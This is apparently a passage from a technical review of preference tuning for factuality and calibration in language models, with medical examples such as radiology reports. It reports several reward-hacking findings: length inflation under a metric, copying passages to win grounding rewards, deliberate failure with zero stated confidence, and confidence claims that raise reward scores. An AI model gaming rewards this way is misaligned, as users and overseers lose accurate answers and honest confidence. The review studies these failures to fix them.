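The evidence on sales is weak because Llama's whole 14% rise comes from one of the three runs in which GPT-4o graded the messages. In the other two, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's increase on social media is much clearer, at roughly 32 more misleading posts out of 1,024, but Llama's rate on the same task fell.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by traits such as age and income. Misleading sales pitches still increased on average, while election disinformation did not change. In a separate check, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is evidence that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it does not show whether real audiences would reward false claims.

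The risk is still plausible enough to act on. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A broker or pharmacy that builds preference pairs from customers' choices should check the winning messages for false claims before training on them.

### Pairs that penalise an invented statement

In radiology, preference tuning has worked well against invented references to earlier scans. Models that write chest X-ray reports often mention scans they never received, because the radiologists' reports in their training data refer to earlier scans. These references can also hide information, since a reader told only that "cardiac size is unchanged" cannot tell whether the heart is enlarged.

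*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to remove references to prior exams from 19,806 reports. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Each edited report was the chosen answer, and its original was the rejected one.

Before tuning, a model built on Llama 2 7B wrote an average of 1.34 lines per report that referred to an earlier scan. Ordinary DPO cut this to 0.42, and a version of DPO that gave half weight to lines unrelated to earlier scans cut it to 0.28.

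SFT on the edited reports barely helped, leaving 1.28 such lines per report. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary. Another explanation is that the SFT model accurately imitated flawed examples. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and by the researchers' keyword count, the edited reports still contained about 1.2 such lines each. DPO learned from the difference between the two versions, so it could improve on imperfect examples. SFT might also have worked with cleaner ones.

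Suppressing the references as strongly as possible was not the best choice. Radiology experts read the reports for 33 X-rays and found major errors in 64% of the untuned model's reports, 64% after ordinary DPO, and 85% with the half-weight version. That is seven more reports with major errors. The sample is small, but a hospital should not accept this trade-off without further testing.

*TrueBrief* (2026) applied a similar idea to summaries, creating rejected answers by changing names and other details or by adding unsupported statements. With DPO, models with fewer than 3 billion parameters wrote summaries that were more faithful to the source. Its advantage over SFT was smaller for larger models.

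### Automatic scores for X-ray reports

The pairs about earlier scans address only one known fault. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aimed to improve reports more broadly without asking radiologists for new judgements. A model produced four reports for each X-ray, and software scored each one against the report a radiologist had already written. The best-scoring report became the chosen answer and the worst became the rejected one.

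They tried two scores: GREEN, which uses a language model to judge a report's clinical content, and BERTScore, which measures general similarity in meaning between two texts. They checked the results with CheXbert, software that looks for 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, in the generated and reference reports. DPO raised the average CheXbert score of CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 47.9 to 51.4 with GREEN and to 53.7 with BERTScore. Average accuracy on six other X-ray tasks did not change.

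BERTScore's lead is surprising because the metric was not designed for medicine. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model over-optimised GREEN. When they used GREEN to choose the training settings, DPO increased the average report length from 56 to 140 words, mostly by repeating statements. The chosen reports had been only about 7% longer than the rejected ones, so DPO greatly amplified a small difference in length.

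Their remedy was a length-controlled score:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / the larger of 1 and (report length / reference length)

A report that scores 0.40 but is twice as long as the radiologist's therefore gets 0.20. Choosing the settings by this score cut the average report length to 69 words, with no change to the preference pairs.

A newer model, CheXagent-2, started with a higher CheXbert score and gained much less. DPO with GREEN raised the score from 55.1 to 56.4, while DPO with BERTScore left it almost unchanged at 55.0. These results are promising for weaker models, but CheXbert's labels do not record which side a finding is on or how large it is. One radiologist reviewed reports for three cases, which is too few to show that the tuned models are safer.

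### How F-DPO uses truth labels

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a more general method, F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), which adds information about truth to ordinary preference pairs:

1. A judge model labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination.
2. If the chosen answer has a 1 and the rejected answer has a 0, the method swaps them.
3. If the chosen answer is now factual and the rejected one is not, training requires an extra margin, λ (lambda), between them.

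For these pairs, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (difference − λ))

The difference is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's, as in DPO. If both answers have the same label, λ drops out and the loss equals DPO's.

In the example about Australia, the judge preferred "Sydney" (label 1) to "Canberra" (label 0). F-DPO swaps them, so "Canberra" becomes the chosen answer. Suppose the log-probability of "Canberra" then rises by 3 and that of "Sydney" falls by 6, the same changes as in the earlier worked example, so the gap between them widens by 9. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO on the swapped pair again has a loss of 0.34. With λ at 20, F-DPO has a loss of −log σ(−1.1), or 1.39, and its push to widen the gap is about 2.6 times as strong.

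Chaduvula and colleagues recommend setting λ to 100. This raises the loss to 9.1, but the push is only 3.5 times as strong as in ordinary DPO, because the loss limits its strength. The larger effect is that the push lasts longer. It falls to half its maximum only when the difference reaches 100, which would probably never happen in most training runs. A developer should therefore watch the true answers for likelihood displacement.

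The training set contained 45,000 pairs of answers. In 20,000 pairs, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was false. Both answers were factual in 15,000 pairs and false in the other 10,000. To get enough false answers, the researchers had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct ones.

The table shows hallucination rates on new prompts from the same collection:

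| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven models and better than the starting model on six. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which hallucinated more after tuning than before. Swapping labels and adding the margin each helped on its own, but combining them helped more. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 0.036 with swapping alone, 0.032 with the margin alone, and 0.008 with both.

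### How far to trust the F-DPO results

Qwen3-8B improved the most, with its hallucination rate on the Skywork prompts falling from 0.424 to 0.084. Some of that improvement may come from better answers in general, because the model started with an unusually low helpfulness score on those prompts. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. Across all seven models, F-DPO lowered the AlpacaEval rate for four and raised it for three, mostly by small amounts.

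GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so F-DPO may have partly taught the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its grades correlated well with human ones (0.8) on a sample of outputs, but they did not measure truth alone. It gave one answer a factuality score of 1 for complying with a request to break an agency's encryption, and gave F-DPO's partial refusal a 9. Some of the gain in "factuality" could therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

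The training labels have a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, unverifiable or missing critical facts. A short, true answer could therefore get the same label as a false one, and swapping the pair would again reward completeness.

The synthetic errors, which a language model makes on request, may differ from those a medical or legal model makes by itself. The labels also treat an answer with one small mistake the same as one that gives a dangerous dose. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of factuality does not specifically cover medicine, law or facts that change over time.

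The best evidence that F-DPO improves more than the scores GPT-4o-mini assigns comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with fixed correct answers. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5% on the multiple-choice version with one correct option, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The method is worth trying in a specialised field, provided that experts check a sample of the labels and a different judge grades the results.

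### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A single label can't show which statement in a long answer is wrong. Claim-by-claim scoring splits the answer into separate factual claims, searches for evidence on each and counts how many the evidence supports. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 80%.

Precision does not measure whether an answer leaves out important facts. A reply about fever that consists of one correct statement has a precision of 100%, even if it omits the emergency advice.

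Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using VeriScore, a tool that checks claims against web searches. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and paired two that differed in precision but had similar lengths. For GRPO, they tested rewards for precision, detail (the number of supported claims) and relevance. The relevance reward depended on whether a judge model rated the new answer better than a reference model's.

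| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised precision but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. DPO restored the detail, but GPT-4o rated the starting model's answers better in most comparisons. Rewarding both precision and detail produced the highest scores on each but the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

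The relevance reward made the answers useful again but slightly reduced their precision. VeriScore still found no support for almost a third of the model's claims, and no human checked the results. Checking claims against web searches may also work poorly for patient records or unpublished contracts.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with omissions more directly by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also rewards general quality and penalises unnecessary length. A developer can test for omissions the same way by asking an expert to list the few facts each answer must contain, then reporting both precision and the number of missing facts.

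### Copying, refusing and hedging

Models that answer from documents can also raise their scores by copying from them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that the supplied passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to count as supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. An empty sentence is one that needs no evidence beyond the question itself.

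| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% |

GRPO achieved a nearly perfect score with short, copied answers, but the share of answers containing the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Penalising copying made the model refuse most questions. DPO also increased copying, though less than GRPO did without the penalty.

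Pham and colleagues' solution gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median reduction in the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves was 38%, and the median increase in the number of such sentences that were supported was 46%. Two judge models rated the full answers about the same as the untrained models' answers, so the benefit to readers is uncertain. Copying is also sometimes right, as when a model quotes a dose from a hospital's guidelines.

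Vague wording is harder to detect than copying or refusal. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs labelled by a judge model made LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, hedge more often. Across three tests, its use of "seems to be" and similar phrases rose from 100 to 407, and "appears to be" and its variants rose from 798 to 1,681. The statement "there appears to be a possible effusion" in an X-ray report is hard to prove wrong, but it may not help the doctor decide what to do. Hedging is useful only if it appears mainly on the claims most likely to be false, so a developer has to check the model's calibration as well as its factuality.

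## Measuring and restoring calibration

Post-training turns a raw model into an assistant through a sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It also makes models far more likely to give wrong answers with near-total confidence. Preference tuning causes part of the increase, and SFT and the chat format cause much of the rest. Developers can partly restore calibration by rescaling the model's probabilities or by fine-tuning it again on questions with known answers, but neither method works reliably. The experiments used models of roughly 2 to 15 billion parameters and mostly trivia, mathematics and exam questions, and none of them tuned a model on specialists' preferences.

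### Three kinds of confidence

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes. For a multiple-choice question, the developer rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1. For a short written answer, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that length alone doesn't lower the score.

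The geometric mean still depends on wording, even when a model's confidence in its answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives an age limit as "three months", with a probability of 0.90 for "three" and 0.99 for "months". The geometric mean is 0.94. Adding eight filler words raises the mean to 0.98 if each has a probability of 0.99, but lowers it to 0.83 if each has a probability of 0.80.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

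Sampled confidence is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing and use each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. This works without access to token probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one.

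Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a score from 0 to 10 requested after each answer. A clinician can read this number directly, but the model generates it like any other text and may write "9 out of 10" after an answer that it gives in only half of its samples. Developers should therefore test the kind of confidence their product will use.

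### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 70 are right, the ECE is 0.25.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the same 100 answers it is

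0.70 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.27

If the model had given all its answers at an honest 70%, the score would be 0.21.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

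Here are three models that each get 70 of 100 answers right:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The second model has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. The third is much more useful, because a nurse who checks the 40 doubtful answers will find 24 of the 30 errors. ECE alone can't distinguish these two models, so a developer should report AUROC or the Brier score with it.

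ECE also needs a large test set. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time in every group, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.11 with 100 questions and about 0.04 with 1,000.

### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

SFT has a natural stopping point. If 60% of the example answers for a certain kind of case are diagnosis A and 40% are diagnosis B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%.

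DPO's optimum does not generally match the split in the preference data. Suppose 60% of physicians prefer answer A to answer B. The DPO loss is lowest when the implied preference is also 60%, which requires a scaled margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the unscaled margin is 4.1. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the policy makes A about 58 times as probable as B, or 98% against 2%. Only a β of 1 would reproduce the physicians' split. Reinforcement learning with the same β has the same optimum as DPO.

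Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They suggest that it carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, correct or not. This is plausible, but they infer it from the overconfidence of tuned models and do not test the link directly.

The pressure is stronger still when each pair has only one label, as most do, because DPO then keeps widening the margin indefinitely. Huang and colleagues prove this for pairs about facts the reference model has not learned. Their proof covers only the answers in the training pairs, so it does not show that the model becomes more confident in wrong answers to new questions.

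### High-confidence errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues tested for this by comparing five raw models with their official instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 general-knowledge questions. They counted an answer as a high-confidence error if it was wrong and its geometric mean probability was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6% were real.

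Each cell below gives the raw model's figure first and the tuned model's second. The wrong share is the percentage of high-confidence answers that were wrong, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | High-confidence errors | Wrong share | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 / 1,366 | 3.9% / 24.8% | 52.3% / 41.6% | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 / 1,768 | 2.6% / 25.6% | 45.9% / 37.9% | 0.04 / 0.40 |
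| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 / 596 | 2.6% / 10.7% | 55.3% / 45.6% | 0.02 / 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 / 560 | 3.2% / 10.5% | 57.7% / 47.6% | 0.02 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 / 2,061 | 3.7% / 23.5% | 51.0% / 43.4% | 0.07 / 0.37 |

High-confidence errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Suppose an information service shows users every answer with a confidence of at least 0.95 and sends the rest to a person. It would show 2,475 answers from the raw Mistral model, about one in 25 of them wrong, or 5,499 from the tuned model, about one in four of them wrong. The tuned model also gives 1,755 more correct answers at high confidence, and some extra errors are expected when more answers are shown. But at the raw model's error rate, 5,499 answers would contain only about 216 errors.

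Raising the confidence threshold helped little. Discarding the least confident fifth of the tuned Mistral model's high-confidence answers raised the accuracy of the rest only from 74.6% to 77.7%. Sampling did not solve the problem either, because the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of these cases. A confidence measure based on repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.78 on raw models and 0.51 on tuned ones. In another test, telling the model to answer "I do not know" when unsure removed only 5.6% of high-confidence errors, along with about a third of the confident correct answers.

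The exact multiples are uncertain. In the same study's breakdown by dataset, the raw Qwen3-8B makes 92 high-confidence errors and the tuned version makes 924, a tenfold rise rather than a 35-fold one. For Mistral 7B, the wrong share in that breakdown rises from 1% to 15%. Accuracy also rises there after tuning, whereas it falls in the main results. Every model that appears in both sets of results shows at least a tenfold increase, so the increase itself is much more certain than its size.

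### How much of the increase comes from DPO

Comparing a raw model with its official tuned version can't isolate the effect of preference tuning from the rest of post-training. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. All four checkpoints answered the same questions, with answers of about three tokens.

| Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint | High-confidence errors | Answers at or above 0.95 | Wrong share |
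|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 63 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 258 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 28.5% | 13.5% |

DPO added 363 high-confidence errors, more than SFT (195) or reinforcement learning (231). But SFT raised the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong by 3.9 points and DPO by 3.6, so the two stages did about equal harm to a reader who relies on the confidence threshold. These results are the best evidence that DPO itself adds to the problem, but stopping after SFT would not avoid it.

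In a second model family, Zephyr, the count of high-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT comes from the way the study measures confidence. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens instead of three, and the filler words pulled the geometric mean below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made more high-confidence errors than the raw model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

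Answer format may explain much of the overall increase too. Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. Huang and colleagues removed the template and counted again:

| Model | Raw model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
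| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template eliminated 49% of the excess errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. The comparison is also imperfect, because the raw models saw two example questions with answers and the tuned models without the template saw none.

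Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the raw ones, so training appears to have an effect of its own. The distinction matters less to users, because they normally use the model with its template and so encounter the full increase in errors.

### One model trained three ways

Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training Qwen3-4B separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each on training data for seven tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and trivia. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows each method's effect on an already overconfident model.

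| Average over seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Yet both lowered ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, because when a model is almost always certain, being right more often narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. That probably explains most of the drop, since GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and cut ECE by 2.8 points, while DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 and cut ECE by 4.6.

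The difference from SFT is clearer in the answers the models were least sure of. On a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the least confident tenth of the SFT model's answers had an average confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 58%. The least confident tenth of the DPO model's answers had the same accuracy but an average confidence of 97%.

The DPO pairs were crude, which may have hurt its results. The rejected answer was a random wrong option or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty reply. DPO's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A model that has only learned to prefer some answer to none is unlikely to separate good answers from bad. Using near misses as the rejected answers might have given a different result.

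### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Reward models can also distort stated confidence. Leng and colleagues added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another, then had reward models score both. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected the answer. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by claiming more confidence without improving its answer.

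PPO's effect on the calibration of a model's stated confidence depends on the training prompts. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence on six sets of questions. The average ECE was 0.43 before PPO. Ordinary PPO, with prompts that did not ask for confidence, lowered the average to 0.41, and ECE fell on four of the six sets. This fits poorly with their statement that PPO worsened calibration. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, the average rose to 0.46, as the reward model's bias would predict.

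They tried two remedies that need no answer key. One retrains the reward model to favour high stated confidence on chosen answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones, and it brought the average ECE down to 0.37. The other removes the confidence score, calculates the reward for the answer alone and then adjusts it:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

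With a stated confidence of 90%, an answer gains 0.8 if it scores one point above the recent average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. This adjustment reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.33.

Neither remedy is enough for specialised work. The second lowered the model's stated confidence overall, but average AUROC stayed at about 0.54, the same as after ordinary PPO, so the model was no better at identifying its errors. The formula also treats a high reward as a sign that the answer is right. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent but false answer, the policy receives a bonus for stating high confidence in it.

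### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to restore calibration. The developer divides the model's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) by a number T, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. On a question with two options, a T of about 3.5 lowers a probability of 95% to 70%. The model needs no further training, and its accuracy does not change because the options stay in the same order.

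Temperature scaling works well when T is chosen using questions that resemble the test questions. Jin and colleagues took four models tuned with DPO or similar methods and tested them on a mixture of exam questions, some of them medical. When they fitted T to the same kind of question, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06.

When they instead fitted the calibration methods on general instructions and tested them on the exam questions, temperature scaling worsened calibration in two of the four models. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for a Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.10 for Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues had found that a temperature fitted on one set of exam questions still improved calibration on another set for all four models they tested. A hospital could probably reuse a temperature for similar questions, but it should fit a new one before moving from exam-style questions to patients' messages.

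Jin and colleagues propose CALM, a training method designed to transfer better. It fine-tunes the model on correct answers while adjusting the loss so that predictions on held-out questions become less concentrated. In the test of transfer from general instructions to exam questions, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the four models. For Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.08, but accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%, a trade-off most clinics would not accept.

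### Fine-tuning again after preference training

Xie and colleagues applied SFT to a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so their result is an example of restoring calibration. SFT also made confidence thresholds useful again. In one experiment, the model looked up documents only when its confidence in an answer fell below a set threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the starting model looked up documents only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from doing so for all of them.

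The source of the training answers affected accuracy. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions supplied with a mathematics dataset cut accuracy on that dataset from 92.5% to 83.1%. When Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct solutions, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. The best-calibrated version was ordinary SFT on the correct answer letter, and adding an explicit calibration penalty made little difference.

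| Model | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, and the models seem to have kept most of what they learned from preference tuning. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original models, the fine-tuned versions won 46% to 62% of the time.

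The calibration gain has been hard to reproduce. Jin and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, applied the same method to the same four models and got an ECE of about 0.24 on all of them, far worse than with temperature scaling. Heavier training may be one reason. Vicuna's accuracy rose by 12 points in the rerun, compared with one point originally, and Xiao and colleagues argue that calibration must suffer once fine-tuning pushes accuracy beyond a certain level. A developer who uses this method should measure ECE at several checkpoints and stop when it begins to rise.

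### Limiting the margin during DPO

Another option is to prevent some of the overconfidence during preference tuning. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that a pair no longer affects training once its scaled margin reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 3.8 (an implied preference of 98%) when the reference model is certain, and falls towards 1.4 (80%) as the reference model becomes less certain. IPO's fixed target for the margin follows the same idea, but Huang and colleagues did not report testing it.

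They trained Mistral 7B for ten epochs with each loss:

| Epoch | Errors, DPO | Errors, with ceiling | ECE, DPO | ECE, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The 35% reduction in high-confidence errors cited in the abstract was measured at epoch 8. After one epoch, the reduction was only 2.4%. Few teams would train for eight epochs, and a team that stopped ordinary DPO after one would have had 1,630 high-confidence errors, close to the 1,559 with the ceiling at epoch 8. Accuracy was 47.6% in both cases. The ceiling helps protect against training for too long, but it does not restore calibration, because ECE still rose throughout training.

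### Paying for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. With the Brier score, for example, a right answer given with confidence c earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is highest when c equals the model's true chance of being right.

When this reward is used alone, a model can earn the maximum of 0 by answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this loophole in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to almost nothing.

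The remedy is to add one point for a right answer. If a model is right with probability p and says so honestly, its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, so the model always gains by trying to answer correctly. But this incentive depends on the weight of the Brier term. Doubling that weight changes the expected reward to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question the model expects to get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate failure.

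The models behaved much as this predicts. On hard questions with some of the source documents removed, a model rewarded only for correctness scored 21.0%. Adding the Brier term to the reward at its normal weight gave a score of 20.3%, but doubling that weight gave only 9.6%. On a set of mathematics problems, doubling the weight reduced accuracy almost to zero. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which in a clinic could be mistaken for caution.

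Tan and colleagues also tested rewards that penalise overconfidence more severely. Under one of them, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with about 1 under the Brier rule. Accuracy with this reward was 33% on the easier problems in the same mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness. That is a drawback for medicine, where the heavier penalty would otherwise be attractive. All these rewards need questions whose answers a program or a reliable judge can mark as right or wrong, so they are better suited to training models to answer questions about drug doses than to write discharge summaries.

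### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it changes | Best evidence | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Spreads out probabilities after training | ECE of 0.02 to 0.06 on familiar questions | Questions with known answers, no training | Can make new kinds of question worse |
| Later SFT | Trains probabilities towards correct answers | ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 in one study | Thousands of answers and a further training run | A rerun of a similar method left ECE near 0.24 |
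| Ceiling on the DPO margin | Stops widening the margin on learned pairs | 35% fewer high-confidence errors at epoch 8 | A changed loss, chosen before DPO | Little benefit in short runs |
| Adjusted reward for stated confidence | Removes the reward for sounding certain | Average ECE from 0.41 to 0.33 | PPO and a reward model | No better at identifying errors |
| Scoring-rule reward | Pays for honest stated confidence | Accuracy largely kept at the right weight | Reinforcement learning and checkable answers | Deliberate failure at the wrong weight |

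Temperature scaling is the sensible first step for a small team that can read token probabilities and has a few hundred realistic questions with known answers. If AUROC is low, rescaling will not help much, because the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A later round of SFT is then worth trying, since it improved both AUROC and ECE in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

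### The gap in medical evidence

The most recent calibration results that include medicine come from Jin and colleagues in August 2026. Their exam questions, like those of Xiao and colleagues, include some from Indian medical entrance exams, but the main results combine these with questions on school science and general knowledge. A method for restoring calibration could therefore work on the combined set but fail on the medical questions. Exam questions also differ from a parent's message about a fever because they state the relevant facts and offer four options.

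The clinical studies of preference tuning measure performance but not calibration. Savage and colleagues compared SFT with DPO using accuracy, F1 scores and quality ratings, none of which depend on the model's confidence. They found that DPO raised accuracy on clinical reasoning, but it could also have made the remaining errors harder to spot.

A team that has both the SFT and DPO checkpoints can compare their calibration with a small test. It can ask both the same questions, in the format users will see, and measure how often answers given with more than 95% confidence are wrong. About 200 such answers from each checkpoint would give a margin of error of roughly four percentage points if a tenth of them are wrong. Collecting that many takes about 800 questions for a model as confident as the tuned Mistral 7B.

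## Comparing the tuned model with its starting point

After picking a checkpoint, the developer tests whether it is better than the SFT model it started from. The developer first measures accuracy on cases kept out of training, looks for abilities the model may have lost, and breaks the results down by type of case. Experts compare the two models' answers last, because their time is scarce.

In the fullest published example, a study of infertility treatment, specialists preferred a different model from the one with the best average automatic scores. The differences in scores and in preferences were both small, and the study covered one hospital, an 8-billion-parameter model and two reviewers.

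### Keeping a test set apart

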